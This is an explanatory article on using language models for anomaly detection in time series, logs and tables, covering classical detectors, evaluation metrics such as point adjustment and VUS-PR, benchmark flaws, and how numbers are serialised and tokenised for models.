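# Language models as anomaly detectors for numbers, logs and time series

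## What an anomaly is and how classical detectors find one

Anomaly detection means finding data that doesn't fit the pattern of the rest. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, doctors to find abnormal heartbeats, and engineers to notice a failing disk. Statisticians were already working on the problem in the nineteenth century, but the use of language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, is recent. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that publications on language models had risen sharply since 2024, faster than those on any other approach. Researchers still judge these models by comparing them with classical detectors, which are statistical or machine-learning methods that use no language model.

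"Departs from the pattern" needs a form that a program can apply. For time series, which are measurements taken in order over time, Zhou and Yu (2024), in *Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?*, give two. Suppose that a rule G predicts each value from the n values before it. The value x_t, measured at time t, is then an anomaly if it misses the prediction by more than a chosen tolerance δ:

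|x_t − G(x_{t−1}, …, x_{t−n})| > δ

If chance plays a part in how the data arises, the definition uses probability instead. The value is an anomaly if, given the recent past, it was less likely than some small number ε:

P(x_t | x_{t−1}, …, x_{t−n}) < ε

The fixed threshold δ and the probability form often agree, but they disagree when the amount of noise varies. An error of 5 units is alarming on a sensor that normally varies by 1 but unremarkable on one that varies by 10, so no single δ suits both. The probability form takes the noise into account.

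Most detectors output an anomaly score, a number that rises with how unusual a point is, and raise an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Zhong and colleagues point out that fixed thresholds degrade quickly once normal behaviour starts to shift.

Both definitions describe how a value looks, not what caused it. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, illustrate the difference with twenty made-up readings. Nineteen lie between 7.3 and 8.0, and one is 17.64. Suppose an investigation then finds that a wrongly set instrument spoiled four of the readings: the 17.64 and three that look ordinary. A method that has only the numbers will not find those three. A rare value can also be genuine, so an alarm is a reason to investigate, and the engineer may find nothing wrong.

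### Ways of departing from a pattern

The easiest anomalies to find are out-of-range values, such as a 45 among readings near 20. Zhou and Yu offer a neat test for them: shuffle the series and they still stand out. Contextual anomalies vanish under shuffling, because only their place in the order makes them odd. They come in several forms:

- A trend anomaly is a change in the rate of rise or fall. In 10, 11, 12, 13, 16, 19, 22, 23, 24, 25 the steps triple for a while and then go back to 1.
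- A frequency anomaly is a change of rhythm. In 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5, 1, 1, 5, 5 the values stay the same and the cycle doubles in length.
- A contextual point anomaly is one value, inside the normal range, that does not fit its surroundings. In 10, 12, 14, 16, 11, 20, 22 the 11 would be unremarkable near the start, but it sits where an 18 belongs.

Context can also come from the calendar. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a widely used survey, gives the example of a temperature of 35°F, which is normal in winter but anomalous in summer at the same place. The survey also describes collective anomalies, in which the items are unusual together but not individually. Its example is an electrocardiogram that stays at a low value for too long. The signal reaches that value on every beat, so only the duration is anomalous.

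### The data and the labels

The studies of language models use three kinds of data. The first is the table, in which each row is a separate record, such as one card payment, and a detector usually treats the rows as unrelated. A payment far above the customer's normal spending is a typical anomaly. If the table also includes dates, context matters here too. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a shopper who spends $100 a week except at Christmas, when $1,000 is normal, so spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly.

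A log is a series of time-stamped text messages that software writes about what it is doing. The order of events in a log often reveals an anomaly. Chandola and colleagues describe a record of computer activity in which a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its memory), a remote login and a file transfer occur one after another. This sequence indicates a typical web-based attack followed by the copying of data to a remote machine, although each of the three events also occurs elsewhere in the record without being anomalous.

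A time series can have one channel (one measured quantity) or many. In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) recorded a distributed storage system once a minute for about 18 hours at a time while they deliberately broke disks, servers and software processes. Each recording has 171 channels and roughly 1,020 time points, or about 175,000 numbers, which is a normal size for machine data but a lot of text when written out.

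Detectors also differ in the labels they need. A supervised detector learns from examples labelled normal or anomalous. These labels are expensive, anomalies are scarce, and the next fault may be of a kind nobody has labelled yet. Many detectors therefore train only on normal data and flag whatever does not resemble it. This is usual for spacecraft, where an anomaly would mean an accident. The literature calls this setting "semi-supervised", though the term has a different meaning elsewhere in machine learning. An unsupervised detector uses raw data with no labels. It relies on anomalies being rare, and Chandola and colleagues warn that it produces many false alarms when they are not.

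### Scoring a point by its distance from the centre

The simplest score is the z-score, which counts how many standard deviations a value lies from the mean:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

A common rule flags any reading with a z-score above 3 or below −3. The readings 20, 21, 19, 20, 22, 20, 45 have a mean of 23.9 and a standard deviation of 8.7, so the last reading has a z-score of (45 − 23.9) / 8.7, or about 2.4, and the rule misses it.

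The 45 goes undetected because it distorts the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. The other six readings have a standard deviation of about 1, which would put the 45 more than twenty standard deviations out. Including it shifts the mean towards 45 and, more importantly, increases the standard deviation by a factor of nearly nine. A larger outlier is no easier to detect, because the standard deviation grows with it; replacing the 45 with 4,500 raises the z-score only to 2.45. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give the maximum z-score for n readings as (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.27 for seven readings. (They divide by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by n, as above, gives a maximum of 2.45.) No z-score can exceed a cut-off of 3 unless there are at least eleven readings.

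Their remedy is to replace both ingredients with medians, which a few wild values barely move. The median of the seven readings is 20. The distances from it are 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 25, and the median of those distances, called the MAD (median absolute deviation), is 1. The modified score is

0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

where the constant puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score for bell-curve data. For the 45 it comes to 16.9, far above the cut-off of 3.5 that Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest. The 22 scores 1.3 and passes as normal. The method has a weakness of its own, which machine data exposes fairly often: if more than half the readings are identical, the MAD is zero and the score is undefined.

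Long recordings can produce false alarms. In data that follow a bell curve, about one reading in 740 is at least 3 standard deviations above the mean by chance. A healthy sensor that reports every minute would therefore cross that threshold about twice a day.

With several channels, a value can be ordinary in each and impossible in combination. Zhong and colleagues call these channel-correlation anomalies. The Mahalanobis distance handles the simplest ones by measuring distance from the centre in units that account for how the channels move together:

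d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the list of channel means and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels varies together. Suppose a server's traffic and processor load have a correlation of 0.9, and both have been rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When both are at +2, as at a busy moment, the distance is 2.1. If load is at +2 but traffic is at −2, the distance is 8.9, although each channel is just as far from its mean as before. Checking the channels one at a time would miss this case. Zhong and colleagues' scoring rule would also miss it if each channel's score came from that channel alone, because the rule requires every channel to pass its own threshold first. Like the z-score, the Mahalanobis distance is vulnerable to outliers in the data, which distort μ and Σ.

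### Scoring a point by its neighbours

Distance from the centre is a poor measure of abnormality when normal data forms several clusters. For example, a server that alternates between idle and busy is almost never in its average state. Nearest-neighbour methods instead score each point by its distance to its k-th closest neighbour, where k is a small number the user picks. A higher score means the point is more isolated.

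This fails when some crowds are denser than others. In 2000 Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF*, described a data set with a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and a stray point just outside the tight one. Say that neighbours in the loose cluster are 10 units apart, neighbours in the tight cluster are 1 unit apart, and the stray is 5 units from the tight cluster. Any distance threshold low enough to catch the stray also flags the whole loose cluster. Their local outlier factor (LOF) gets round this by comparing each point's density with that of its own neighbours. It works in four steps:

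1. For each point, find the k nearest neighbours and note the distance to the k-th, its k-distance.
2. Measure the distance from point p to each neighbour o, but never let it count as less than o's own k-distance. This smooths out random differences between points that lie very close together.
3. Average these distances over p's neighbours and take the inverse. The result is p's local density.
4. Divide each neighbour's density by p's density and average the ratios. That average is the LOF.

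A point deep inside a cluster, whether loose or tight, has about the same density as its neighbours, so its LOF is close to 1. The stray point has about a fifth of its neighbours' density, so its LOF is about 5, and a single threshold now separates it from both clusters.

Isolation forest, which Fei Tony Liu and two colleagues introduced in 2008, measures neither distance nor density. Liu (2017), in *Anomaly detection using isolation*, starts from the observation that anomalies are few and different, which makes them easy to cut off from everything else. The algorithm takes a random sample of the data, picks a column at random, and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that column's minimum and maximum. It keeps cutting the pieces in the same way until each point is alone or the tree of cuts reaches a depth limit. It then builds many such trees and averages the number of cuts,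 h(x), that it took to isolate each point x. The score is

s(x) = 2^(−average h(x) / c(m))

where c(m) is the average number of cuts to expect in a tree built on m points. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly and scores well below 0.5 a normal point. In the seven readings above, the first cut falls somewhere between 19 and 45, and with a probability of 23/26, or 88%, it lands in the empty stretch between 22 and 45. One cut then isolates the outlier. Isolating the 21 usually takes at least three.

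None of these methods uses the order of the readings. Given single readings, they return the same scores for a shuffled series, so they cannot find the 11 in 10, 12, 14, 16, 11, 20, 22. The usual fix is to slide a window along the series and treat each stretch of, say, 50 readings as one item. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for streaming data, describes a family of methods that look for discords, the stretches whose nearest neighbours are unusually far away. The matrix profile is the standard tool for finding them. For every window, it records the distance to the most similar window that doesn't overlap it. A normal heartbeat has close matches throughout the recording and gets a low value, while an irregular one has no good match and shows up as a peak. The method needs no training and has few settings besides the window length. It misses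 a fault that happens twice in the same way, because each occurrence is a close match for the other.

### Scoring a point by how badly a model predicts it

Forecasting detectors apply the prediction-error definition directly. A model takes the last m readings and predicts the next p, and the score is the average squared gap between the predicted values x̂ and the actual ones:

score = (1/p) × Σ ‖x_k − x̂_k‖²

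The model can be anything from a line of arithmetic to a large neural network. A simple forecaster might assume that each step repeats the last one. Given the series 10, 12, 14, 16, 11, 20, 22, it predicts 18 instead of 11, an error of 7. It then uses the 11 to make its next forecast. The last step was −5, so it predicts 6 instead of 20, an error of 14. The largest error therefore falls one place after the anomaly, on a normal value. Better forecasters reduce this effect by using more past values, but the anomaly is still part of their input.

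Reconstruction detectors try to reproduce the current readings instead of forecasting the next ones. They typically use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a window of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the window from them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal windows well. The score is again the squared gap, this time between the window and its copy. Zhong and colleagues note that the network commonly fails by generalising too well, so that it rebuilds anomalies too.

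According to *MSAD* (2025), a study of how to choose a detector for a given series, forecasting and reconstruction are particularly accurate on contextual anomalies that stay within the normal range. But the study also found that the most accurate detector differed from one series to the next, even when the anomalies were of the same type. The result of comparing a language model with a classical detector can therefore depend on which classical detector is chosen.

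### Why people turned to language models

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Zhou and Yu point out that when a series is written as text, the probability of the next token given the earlier ones closely resembles P(x_t | past), the quantity used in the probability definition of an anomaly. Language models were attractive partly because they might not need training for each new data set. Users have to train an autoencoder on the normal behavior of each machine, whereas they could give a ready-made language model an unfamiliar series with no solved examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). People also hoped that the model's general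 knowledge would supply context. A user can also tell it in a sentence that a server runs its backups at two in the morning, which a z-score has no way of using. A classical detector returns a number, but an engineer with 171 channels wants to know which component failed and how serious the failure is. Stanzione and colleagues therefore regard language models as a promising way to produce readable accounts of anomalies. Much of this was conjecture when the idea took hold. Zhou and Yu observed in 2024 that researchers had proposed many explanations of how language models handle time series, mostly in work on forecasting, without controlled experiments to test them.

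## How detection is scored and where benchmarks mislead

Whether a language model beats a classical detector depends partly on how researchers keep score. The usual measures compare the detector's verdict with the true label, one time step (or one table row) at a time. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the share of anomalous steps that the detector flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

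precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

True positives (TP) are the anomalous steps that the detector flagged, false positives (FP) are the normal steps it flagged, and false negatives (FN) are the anomalous steps it missed. Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. If 1% of steps are anomalous and a detector flags every step, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.01, so its F1 is only about 0.02.

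### Giving credit for a near miss

Pointwise F1 suits tables, where each row is independent, but in a time series it penalizes small timing errors. Suppose the true anomaly covers steps 500 to 509 and the alarm covers steps 512 to 521. They share no steps, so F1 is zero, even though an engineer who followed up the alarm would probably find the fault at once. Such offsets are common. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators disagree about where an anomaly begins, and that forecasters and autoencoders often react slightly before or after it.

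Affiliation F1, which Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) introduced in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, replaces overlap with distance. It works as follows:

1. Divide the time axis into zones, one per true anomaly, by assigning every step to the nearest anomaly.
2. For each flagged step, measure the distance to the zone's anomaly, and convert it into the probability that a step picked at random from the zone would lie at least as far away. The average is the zone's precision.
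3. Do the same in the other direction, from each anomalous step to the nearest alarm. The average is the zone's recall, which is zero if the zone has no alarm.
4. Average precision and recall over the zones (leaving zones without alarms out of the precision) and take the harmonic mean.

In a series of 1,000 steps with no other anomaly, the late alarm above has a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.986, so its affiliation F1 is 0.98, which seems fair. But an alarm at steps 700 to 709, which doesn't help find the fault, still gets 0.60. Flagging the entire series gets about 0.67, because recall is then perfect and Huet and colleagues show that precision is close to one half. An affiliation F1 of 0.6 is therefore a poor result, even though it would look respectable as an ordinary F1.

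VUS-PR (volume under the surface, for precision and recall) handles near misses differently and also avoids the choice of a threshold. It surrounds each true anomaly with a buffer of b steps, in which the label falls gradually from 1 at the anomaly's edge to about 0.71 before dropping to zero. With a buffer of 20 steps, step 512 in the example has a label of 0.97 and step 521 a label of 0.85, so an alarm there earns most of the credit. The measure then sweeps the threshold across the whole range of anomaly scores, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve, AUC-PR. Recall here includes a penalty for every anomaly that no alarm touches. Repeating this for every buffer length from 0 to a maximum L and averaging gives

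VUS-PR = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ AUC-PR_b

Boniol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *VUS*, compared measures on 900 series and found that those that need no threshold were more robust to noise and misalignment. VUS-PR still depends on the maximum buffer length, L. Sylligardos and colleagues found that random anomaly scores average a VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with buffers of up to 128 steps, so VUS-PR values from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same L.

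A prompted language model usually answers with a list of steps or intervals, which is enough for precision, recall, F1 and affiliation F1 because they take yes-or-no verdicts. VUS-PR is meant for graded scores at every step. It can be computed from zeros and ones, but then every threshold between them produces the same alarms, so the curve rests on a single operating point. One could ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that flag a step as a coarse score. Yes-or-no measures can also disadvantage the language model, because a classical detector's scores are turned into verdicts with a threshold that can be tuned, and a prompted model has no such threshold. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, note that researchers often use the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test labels.

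Researchers do not always calculate F1 the same way. In *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a system called SigLLM and counted an anomaly as found if an alarm overlapped any part of it. Zhou and Yu used affiliation F1, which they called "affinity F1". The two sets of scores are on different scales and should not be compared directly.

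### Point adjustment

For years, many papers on time series used a more generous rule called point adjustment. Under this rule, a detector that flags at least one step of an anomalous stretch gets credit for the entire stretch when F1 is computed. This is fairly sensible, because one alert during a fault is enough to send an engineer. But it can also give random guesses a high score, because a single lucky flag counts as detecting the whole stretch.

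A detector that flags 1% of steps at random has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of hitting a 100-step anomaly at least once, and a more than 99% chance of hitting a 500-step one. In a series of 2,000 steps with one 100-step anomaly, it might raise 20 alarms, one of them inside the anomaly. Before adjustment, its precision is 0.05, its recall 0.01 and its F1 0.02. Adjustment credits it with all 100 anomalous steps because it flagged one of them, which raises precision to 0.84, recall to 1 and F1 to 0.91. The distortion is mostly in precision, because the 100 credited steps far outnumber the 19 false alarms. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a taxonomy of measures, recommends a composite F-score when one warning per anomaly is enough. This score calculates recall by anomaly but precision by step, and would give the random detector about 0.10.

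Kim and colleagues drew every anomaly score from a random number generator for five widely used data sets. The F1 was between 0.80 and 0.97 with point adjustment, and between 0.08 and 0.23 without it. On four of the five data sets, the adjusted random scores beat all seven published deep-learning detectors in the comparison. The exception was a set of server recordings whose anomalies are short, about 90 steps on average, and so harder to flag by chance.

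Kim and colleagues also compared the seven detectors, without point adjustment, with two baselines that learn nothing: a neural network with random, untrained weights, and the size of the input values. A published detector beat both baselines in only 9 of 35 cases. They proposed adjusting an anomalous stretch only if the detector flags more than K% of it, with K chosen by the researcher.

Others turned to affiliation F1 and the VUS measures. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested these replacements on random scores too, using the UCR archive, which contains 250 series with one anomaly each. The table gives median results, with the F1 measures computed at each detector's best threshold.

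| Measure | What it takes | Random scores | Best of six classical detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise F1 | yes-or-no verdicts | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| F1 after point adjustment | yes-or-no verdicts | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Affiliation F1 | yes-or-no verdicts | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| VUS-PR | graded scores | 0.01 | 0.47 |

A single random run reached 90% of the best classical result on 11% of series under affiliation F1 and on 2% under VUS-PR. When only the best of 41 random runs was reported, those shares rose to 98% and 8%. On data from the company Numenta, the best-of-41 share under VUS-PR was 25%. This matters for language models because a researcher can easily try a dozen prompts, number formats and models. If the researcher uses the test labels to choose which one to report, the result will look better than it should, and more so under affiliation F1.

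### Trivial and mislabelled benchmarks

A sound measure doesn't help if the test data are bad. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular collections, which include data from Yahoo, Numenta and NASA and a set of server recordings. They argued that most of the series in these collections are unfit for comparing detectors.

Their best-known complaint is that the problems are too easy. They tried to solve each of Yahoo's 367 series with one line of code, such as a rule that flags any step where the value jumps by more than a fixed amount, and succeeded on 316, or 86%. More than half needed only a well-chosen constant. They found the constants by brute force, separately for each series and using the labels, so 86% is not the accuracy of a detector that anyone could have deployed. The result does show that simple rules can separate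 most of these anomalies from normal data, so a complex model's success on these series is not evidence that its complexity was needed.

The labels are also unreliable. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving, Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that equally deserve the label, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that flagged those events would be scored as raising false alarms. In one NASA recording, the signal freezes three times in essentially the same way, but the labels mark only one freeze.

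Some series have far too much of their data marked as anomalous. In three NASA series, a single marked stretch fills more than half of the test data. Anomalies also cluster near the end of recordings because machines often run until they fail. A program that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning these collections and built the UCR archive as a replacement. Each series has one anomaly, and the detector only has to say where it is most likely to be. For some series they used independent evidence to confirm the anomaly, for example an electrocardiogram recorded alongside a pulse signal. Researchers did not all follow the advice. The 11 data sets on which Alnegheimish and colleagues tested SigLLM four years later all come from Yahoo, NASA and Numenta. A failure on an easy series still tells us something, provided the label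 is right. A success tells us much less. (The public log data sets have weaknesses of their own.)

### TSB-AD and TAB

Liu and Paparrizos responded in 2024 with TSB-AD, a benchmark that cleans up and combines older collections. According to *PaAno* (2026), it corrects inconsistent labels and has a more realistic distribution of anomalies. *Patch-based Memory Gate Model in Time Series Foundation Model* (2025) reports that the curators kept 228 of the 250 UCR series, 28 of Numenta's 58 and 259 of Yahoo's 367. The univariate part of TSB-AD has 870 series from 23 data sets.

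This addresses the labelling problems better than the triviality of the series. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of the original Yahoo series with one line of code. Even if all 108 of the Yahoo series removed were among those, 208 of the remaining 259 would still be that easy, unless relabelling has made them harder. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) lists only 30 Yahoo series in the evaluation set, so they affect the final ranking less than these counts suggest.

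The protocol is stricter than earlier ones. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes 350 univariate and 180 multivariate series for evaluation, with another 48 univariate and 20 multivariate series for tuning. The benchmark reports nine measures, including point-adjusted F1, but VUS-PR is the main one. *PaAno+* (2026) gives average lengths of about 52,000 steps for the univariate series and 109,000 for the multivariate ones, with anomalies making up 4.5% and 5.0% of the data. Most machines in operation have far fewer anomalies, so precision will usually be lower in practice. Series this long are also hard for language models to handle, and some studies use only part of the benchmark. *Tiny but Trusted*, which tests a vision-language model on plots of the data, follows earlier work in using eight of the 23 univariate data sets, so its results can't be ranked alongside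 those from the full set.

Simple methods have held up well. Berghaus (2026), in *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, writes that deep models can be more competitive on multivariate data, but that k-means and nearest-neighbour detectors remain among the leading baselines. The k-means detector groups normal windows into clusters and scores a new window by its distance from the nearest cluster centre. In Berghaus's own test on 16 of TSB-AD's data sets, a short program written by a language model ranked first most often. It uses no neural network and applies the Mahalanobis distance to the rhythms in each window. Time-RCD, a large neural network pretrained on many time series, came closest, and the other deep detectors trailed further behind.

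Berghaus also used TAB, a newer benchmark with 816 univariate and 214 multivariate series. It runs all detectors through one pipeline and reports VUS-PR, affiliation F1 and three related measures. On the univariate series, k-means was the strongest detector on precision-based measures such as VUS-PR. On the multivariate series, the short program led on all four area- and volume-based measures but ranked only in the middle on affiliation F1, because it produces sharp peaks and broad alarms score higher on that measure. The winner can therefore change with the measure, even on the same data with the same detectors. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which detectors are best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

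### When the test is in the training data

Unlike a z-score, a language model could do well on a public benchmark by recalling the answers, if the benchmark was in its training text. The UCR archive is especially vulnerable to this because its file names contain the answers. For example, the name of one pulse recording ends in 2500_5400_5600, which means that the training portion of the series ends at step 2,500 and the anomaly lies between steps 5,400 and 5,600. The dates of the taxi anomalies also appear in many papers.

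Alnegheimish and colleagues acknowledge the risk and give two reasons to think it is small in SigLLM. The first is that they convert each series into an unusual string. They subtract the minimum, round the values, drop the decimal point and, for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, put spaces between the digits, so that 0.2437, 0.3087 becomes "2 4 4 , 3 0 9". This should make word-for-word recall harder, but it is weak protection against anything else, because the conversion preserves the shape of the series and they describe it as reversible up to rounding. They did not space the digits for Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, so the text of a series of whole-number counts with a minimum of zero, which needs no shifting or rounding, would hardly change. Giving the model short windows with no file name attached probably helps more, although Alnegheimish and colleagues do not make that argument.

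Their second reason is that models are trained to predict the next token, not to find anomalies. This applies when they prompt the model to list the anomalies, but not to SigLLM's other method, which detects anomalies by forecasting the series through next-token prediction. Memorisation could even lower that method's score, because a model that had memorised the series would predict the anomaly correctly and leave no error to detect.

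Alnegheimish and colleagues did not test either reason. One direct test would be to give the model the start of a benchmark file and check whether it continues the digits exactly. Another would be to compare its accuracy on published series with its accuracy on new series of the same kind and difficulty. When asked to list anomalies, GPT-3.5 had an average F1 of only 0.13 and Mistral-7B 0.22, which suggests that neither of these 2023 models was recalling memorized labels. The scores are not evidence about later models, which have more recent training data. Generating new series avoids the problem more reliably. Zhou and Yu did this for their controlled experiments, but artificial anomalies may be simpler than those of a real machine.

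## Turning numbers into text

A language model works on text, so a program must first convert a series into a string, a conversion called serialization. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a serialization method for forecasting, which the SigLLM system of Alnegheimish and colleagues adapts to anomaly detection. Each step of the conversion discards information, some of which matters for finding anomalies.

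### The SigLLM conversion

The program first subtracts the smallest value in the series from every value. This preserves the gaps between readings and removes negative numbers, which saves a token for each minus sign, but it also discards the absolute level. A freezer at −18° and an oven at 200° that fluctuate in the same way produce the same text, so the model can't use background knowledge about freezer temperatures to detect a freezer that is too warm. One erroneous low reading can also inflate all the other values. If a sensor that normally reads about 20 reports −5,000 once, every normal value becomes a number near 5,020.

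Next, the program rounds each value to a fixed number of decimals and drops the decimal point. Alnegheimish and colleagues give this example, with three decimals:

0.2437, 0.3087, 0.002, 0.462 → "244,309,2,462"

The example skips the subtraction, which would have produced "242,307,0,460". Dropping the decimal point is harmless because every value has the same number of decimals. Rounding erases small differences, so a sensor that normally varies by 0.0002 may become a row of identical numbers. GPT-3.5 returned a "repetitive prompt" error for windows of identical values, which affected 36 of the 80 NASA series and up to 85% of the windows. Alnegheimish and colleagues counted those windows as having no detectable anomalies.

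Gruver and colleagues also rescale the data so that a chosen percentile of the values equals 1. They use a percentile rather than the maximum so that the model's input includes a few numbers with an extra digit, from which it can learn that larger values occur. SigLLM does not rescale, because rounding would lose more information if the values were squeezed into a small range.

The program then cuts the series into overlapping windows. GPT-3.5 accepted 16,000 tokens and Mistral-7B 32,000, but GPU memory set a tighter limit. When the model had to list anomalies, each window held 500 values for the NASA series and 200 for the others, and each value appeared in about five windows. The model processes each window without the rest of the series. At one reading a minute, 200 values cover 3 hours and 20 minutes, so a window that contains one night's backup does not contain the previous night's.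 For forecasting, the windows held only 140 values, and Alnegheimish and colleagues noticed this was too short to capture the trend in one of their series.

For GPT-3.5 only, a last step puts spaces between the digits:

"244,309,2,462" → "2 4 4 , 3 0 9 , 2 , 4 6 2"

### How tokenizers split numbers

The spaces are there because of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and replaces each one with an ID number. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which gives a token to any sequence of characters that is common enough in a large body of text. This works well for words but splits numbers awkwardly. Gruver and colleagues found that GPT-3's tokenizer cut 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and that changing one digit could change the whole split. The IDs also don't reflect the size of the numbers. Alnegheimish and colleagues give an example for GPT in which 234 has the ID 11727, 595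 has 22754 and 678 has 17458, so a model has to learn from its training text that 234 is close to 235.

Putting spaces between digits makes the GPT tokenizer give each digit its own token, so the model works with ten symbols instead of hundreds. Gruver and colleagues found that this improved GPT-3's forecasts, partly because the model was less likely to generate an unusual token that threw off the rest of the forecast. Spaces made LLaMA-2's forecasts worse. Its tokenizer already gave each digit its own token, so the spaces only added tokens that carried no information, and the spaced text may have looked unlike anything in its training data. Alnegheimish and colleagues found the same difference between GPT-3.5 and Mistral, although they illustrate it with a single advertising series. The trick was already less useful by 2024, when Zhou and Yu found that it helped GPT-4o-mini only on trend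 anomalies.

One token per digit also makes it easy to get a probability for a whole number, which the probability definition of an anomaly requires. Given the earlier readings, it is the product of the probabilities of the tokens:

P("244,") = P(2) × P(4 | 2) × P(4 | 24) × P(comma | 244)

If the four factors are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 1, their product is 0.06. Because of the rounding, this is the probability that the value falls in an interval 0.001 wide. Gruver and colleagues spread this probability evenly over the interval, which gives a density of 0.06 / 0.001 = 60.

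Tokenizers still differ in how they split numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also uses one token per digit and that the other models in its comparison mostly use chunks of up to three digits.

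Chunks save space, since "244" takes one token instead of three, but in longer numbers the place value of a chunk can vary. A tokenizer that works from left to right splits 9990 into 999|0 and 10010 into 100|10. The value rises by only 20, but every token changes, and the first one represents hundreds instead of tens. Grouping from the right gives 9|990 and 10|010, where the first token represents thousands both times. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a tokenizer that does this, citing evidence that it improves arithmetic. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for comparing tokenizers, measures both how closely the splits follow this right-aligned grouping and whether numbers of the same length always split the same way. Scaling the values to three digits or fewer before giving them to a model avoids the problem. It isn't clear how much better number handling would improve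 detection, because Zhou and Yu found that impairing a model's arithmetic barely affected its detection of anomalies.

### How much text a machine produces

One recording of Stanzione and colleagues' storage cluster has 171 channels of about 1,021 readings each. At four tokens per reading (three digits and a comma), the recording takes about 700,000 tokens. With a tokenizer that encodes three digits as one token, it would take about 350,000. Putting spaces between the digits would raise the count to about 1.4 million with a tokenizer like LLaMA-2's.

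At four tokens per value, GPT-3.5's 16,000-token context window would have held 23 minutes of this recording, and GPT-4o-mini's 128,000-token window would have held about three hours. Models with windows of around a million tokens, available since 2024, can hold all 18 hours. A week of readings from the same cluster would need 6.9 million tokens.

Long recordings were still a problem in 2026. Zumarraga, Steno and colleagues built a benchmark called AnomalyXL for *TimeRLM* (2026), using artificial series of 16,000 to 131,000 points with up to 16 channels. The largest possible recording has about 2.1 million values, which take up more than 8 million tokens as text. When the text was too long for a model's window, they kept only readings at a regular interval, such as every second or third one.

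The order of the values also matters when there are many channels. If each line holds one minute of the cluster's data, successive readings of the same channel are 171 values apart, or nearly 700 tokens, which makes a sudden jump in one channel harder to spot. If each line holds one channel, successive readings are adjacent, but the readings of two channels at the same moment are at least 4,000 tokens apart, which makes a broken relationship between channels harder to spot.

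A model may use data poorly even when it fits in the context window. Zhou and Yu shortened series of 1,000 steps to 300 by interpolation and found that detection consistently improved, although long inputs hurt GPT-4o-mini less than the other three models. They used models from 2024 and anomalies that lasted at least five steps, so shortening could blur an anomaly but never remove it. In SigLLM's forecasting method, however, windows of 100 values worked worse than windows of 140, which worked as well as windows of 200.

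Zumarraga and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on much longer series. They scored each answer by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true stretches divided by the total length they cover together. A prediction of the right length that starts half a stretch too late scores 0.33. The best average among methods that read the series in a single pass was 0.329. Letting a model examine the series through code raised it to 0.682. Some of that gap may arise because readings were dropped to make the text fit, rather than because models have difficulty using a long input.

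### Saying where the anomaly is

In the string "244,309,2,462", nothing marks the 2 as the third value. To report its position, the model has to count commas, and there may be hundreds of them in a window of 500 values. When Alnegheimish and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the positions of anomalies, it often returned positions beyond the end of the sequence. Mistral-7B returned the anomalous values instead of their positions.

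Alnegheimish and colleagues therefore asked both models for values and had a program look up where those values occurred. The models then don't have to count, but the program marks every place in the window where a value appears. Suppose a temperature cycles between 10 and 30 each day and reads 12 one afternoon, when it should be 29. If the model correctly returns 12, the program also flags the normal 12s at night. This problem is serious for contextual anomalies like this one, but rare for out-of-range values, which seldom appear elsewhere in the window. Rounding makes it worse by creating more identical values. These extra flags may account for some of SigLLM's many false alarms.

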